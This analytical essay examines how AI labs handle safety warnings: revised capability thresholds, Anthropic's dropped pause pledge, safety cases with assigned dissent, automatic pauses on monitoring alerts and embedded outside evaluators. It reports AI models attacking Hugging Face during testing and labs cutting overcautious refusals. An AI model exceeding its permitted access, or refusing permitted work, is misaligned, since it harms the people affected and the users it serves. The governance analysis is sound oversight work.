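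OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking worked somewhat like this in 2026. OpenAI's rules already required stronger safeguards at that level, so the company only had to decide whether Astra had reached it. But the level describes an ability rather than a score, so somebody still had to judge whether Astra fit the description. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the rules that August, after Astra came close to the threshold. The company was adding expensive monitoring at the time, so a company under pressure doesn't always loosen its rules.

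Anthropic has moved further away from fixed tests. In October 2024 it stopped using tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or prove too cautious. Instead, it began to require an argument that a model was well short of each threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its reasons for avoiding fixed tests are good, but without such tests executives again have to decide whose assessment to believe.

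A company can also change a threshold that is about to cost it something. Anthropic's original policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. It now promises to delay a model only in narrower circumstances:

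- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

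Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The company says it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and falling behind when it withdrew the pledge, but thought that choice likely enough to prepare for.

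GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Since April, the policy has said that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Critics care more about what the old policy led them to expect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless. Thresholds did lead both companies to add safeguards, so that judgment goes too far, but safety staff can't rely on a threshold that executives are free to move.

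Smaller changes to safety rules attract less attention. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it narrowed its security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may well be right, but because of the timing, nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same view if its security had already met the old standard.

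Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes a list of them. This makes any loosening visible but doesn't prevent it. A lab could go further by applying any looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train. Executives would then have to loosen the rule before they knew which model it would help.

A threshold also protects nobody if the lab tests a model under one set of conditions and uses it under another. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, said labs often run models internally with important safeguards switched off, so the tests they publish may not represent how the models are used.

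### Making developers show that a model is safe

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a lab can't proceed without one, inconclusive evidence counts against going ahead, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it counted in favor. Safety staff only have to find a flaw in the argument, and colleagues can check the flaw for themselves.

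On September 28, 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.) The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

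1. The training team writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it confines it and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
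4. If a new problem undermines the case later, such as a security flaw, the company pauses every run that depends on it.

Assigned dissent may be the most useful of these rules for safety staff. When someone volunteers an objection, her colleagues have a reason to wonder about her motives and remember her last mistake. They don't have that reason if finding objections is her job that week, and she would look bad only if she missed one. The vetoes help less because they belong to a few senior people who may have stopped listening to the staff below them. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff.

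OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's November rules extended safety reviews to those later stages.

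Other industries have more experience with safety cases, including bad ones. In September 2006, a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open without telling its customer, and that most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

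The people who wrote and accepted the Nimrod's safety case had seen an uneventful record, the same kind that makes executives doubt a warning. Reviewers in a lab who believe that safety staff always exaggerate may likewise treat a safety case as a formality and accept a thin one. A lab can also set its standard too high. Nobody can prove that a very capable model is harmless, so a lab that demanded near-certainty would have to stop work or, more probably, quietly lower its standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as "safe enough" if it does not pose an unacceptable risk, so whoever reads the case must still make the hard decision about what risk is acceptable.

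### Cheaper precautions

A cheaper precaution lowers the action threshold, C / L, and the lab loses less each time the alarm is false. Suppose that a model might cause a loss of $1 billion, and that the lab has three options:

| Precaution | Cost (C) | Loss prevented if the danger is real (L) | Threshold (C / L) | False alarms it can afford per real danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancel the release** | $200 million | $1,000 million | 20% | 4 |
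| **Release to vetted customers only** | $20 million | $800 million | 2.5% | 39 |
| **Hold the model for two weeks of tests** | $5 million | $500 million | 1% | 99 |

If safety staff put the danger at 3 percent and ask for cancellation, executives should refuse even if they trust the staff completely. If the staff instead ask for a two-week hold, executives should agree even if they halve the estimate because of an old false alarm.

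Having a cheap option also makes the expensive one harder to justify. Cancelling costs $180 million more than restricting access and prevents only another $200 million of loss, so it is the better choice only if the danger is more than 90 percent likely. That threshold falls if the restriction works badly. If vetted customers let the model leak, so that restricting access prevents only $300 million of the loss, cancelling is the better choice once the danger is more than about 26 percent likely. Executives who want to release a model have a reason to overestimate what a partial precaution will achieve, so a lab should test the precaution as well as the model.

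OpenAI took a middle course in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It rated the model Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as serious. If the Critical rating later looks exaggerated, OpenAI will have lost some sales, but defenders will still have had use of the model. However, restricting release doesn't prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

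Screening software costs the lab even less, but its false alarms affect customers. A lab can lose patience with the software, much as executives lose patience with staff. Axios reported that after complaints about refusals, Anthropic adjusted its September models to intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60 percent less often on security work. The figures don't show how many of the eliminated interventions had been unnecessary.

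A temporary precaution needs a rule for ending it. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its new models by six weeks. The delay applies until January, when the company will review it and extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Amodei said the decision wasn't linked to any incident, so if nothing bad happens before January, no member of the safety staff will look foolish for having predicted harm.

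### Stopping without blame

Some workplaces let almost anyone interrupt the work, and expect most interruptions to be unnecessary. A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops. Managers are supposed to thank the worker either way. Steve Schifferes reported for the BBC in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it only twice a week. He blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers at Ford. The figures don't show how many pulls were needless, but Ford's low number is much more likely to mean that workers were reluctant to pull the cord than that there were almost no faults.

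Many hospitals have a rapid-response team that any nurse can call to a patient who is getting worse, without first persuading a doctor. The nurse can call because of a measurement, such as a very fast pulse, or simply because she is worried. In the MERIT trial, published in The Lancet in 2005, researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new teams | Hospitals with the new teams |
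|---|---|---|
| **Emergency calls** | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| **Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care** | 5.86 | 5.31 |

The second difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it was real, the hospitals made about ten extra calls for each bad outcome they avoided. Later evidence is somewhat better. A 2010 review by Paul Chan and colleagues linked the teams to about a third fewer cardiac arrests among adults outside intensive care, though not to a clear fall in deaths.

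The trial also found that staff had called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. Fear of blame seems to explain little of this failure to call. When Daryl Jones and colleagues surveyed 351 nurses at a Melbourne hospital with a team in 2006, only 2 percent said they held back because others might criticise their care, and 10 percent because others might say the patient wasn't ill enough. But 72 percent said they would call the ward doctor first, although the rules told them to call the team and allowed them to bypass the hierarchy.

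Pilots show the same reluctance. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or out of line as it nears the runway, its approach is unstable, and airline rules require the crew to go around, meaning climb away and try again. Many airlines promise not to punish a pilot for this. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews went around after only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. About 4 percent of all approaches are unstable, so in 10,000 approaches roughly 400 crews should go around and about 12 do. Nearly all the others land safely and learn that the rule was unnecessary that day. A promise not to punish pilots removes their fear of going around, but it doesn't convince them that an unstable approach is dangerous when they have seen many end safely.

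OpenAI's monitoring rules depend less on anyone having the nerve to stop work. When its software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security. Under the September guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. As on Toyota's production line, work stops unless someone resolves the problem, so nobody has to justify stopping it. The weakness is that the person who decides whether an alert is false may have alarm fatigue.

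The rule covers alerts from software, but an employee with her own concern still has to consider what happened to others. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the three maintain they acted within their responsibilities, and that OpenAI accused them of passing information to an outside review group, among others. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, a colleague who wants to discuss a danger with someone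 outside the company now has a reason to hesitate.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time and argued that the industry's culture is a deeper problem than any particular rule. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, because people determined to get around a rule will manage it. The example of the cords at the Ford plant supports this view, but Robinson's advice is hard to act on because a company can't build trust as quickly as it can adopt a rule.

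### Outside evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An outside evaluator has had no part in the lab's old quarrels and can repeat a warning that executives no longer take seriously from their own staff.

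Anthropic and OpenAI then tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. The agreements the companies reached differ considerably.

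| | Anthropic with METR (October 15) | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (November 16) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A set topic for each evaluator, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| **Access** | Six people, with tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legal advice or model designs | Materials chosen for each topic, and no access to the company's Slack messages |
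| **Publication** | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly | Varies; Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic's other partners get less access. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that these brief pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. He also argues that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three fired researchers made a similar complaint. Judging by the published terms, they are right about the pledge, though OpenAI could still extend the access when the pilots end.

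The companies also choose their evaluators. The first one Anthropic named was Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these ties matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the readings tended to come in just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

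Evaluators can lose credibility the same way safety staff do. If an evaluator gives a warning and nothing goes wrong for a year, executives could let a four-month pilot lapse and hire someone calmer, so evaluators have as much reason as employees to keep quiet. An evaluator who always reassures the lab will be welcome there longer, but the public will have less and less reason to believe the reports.

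Evaluators who work at several labs see more models than the staff of any one lab, so they could build a record of being right about when to raise an alarm and when not to much sooner. But the labs may prevent this. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.
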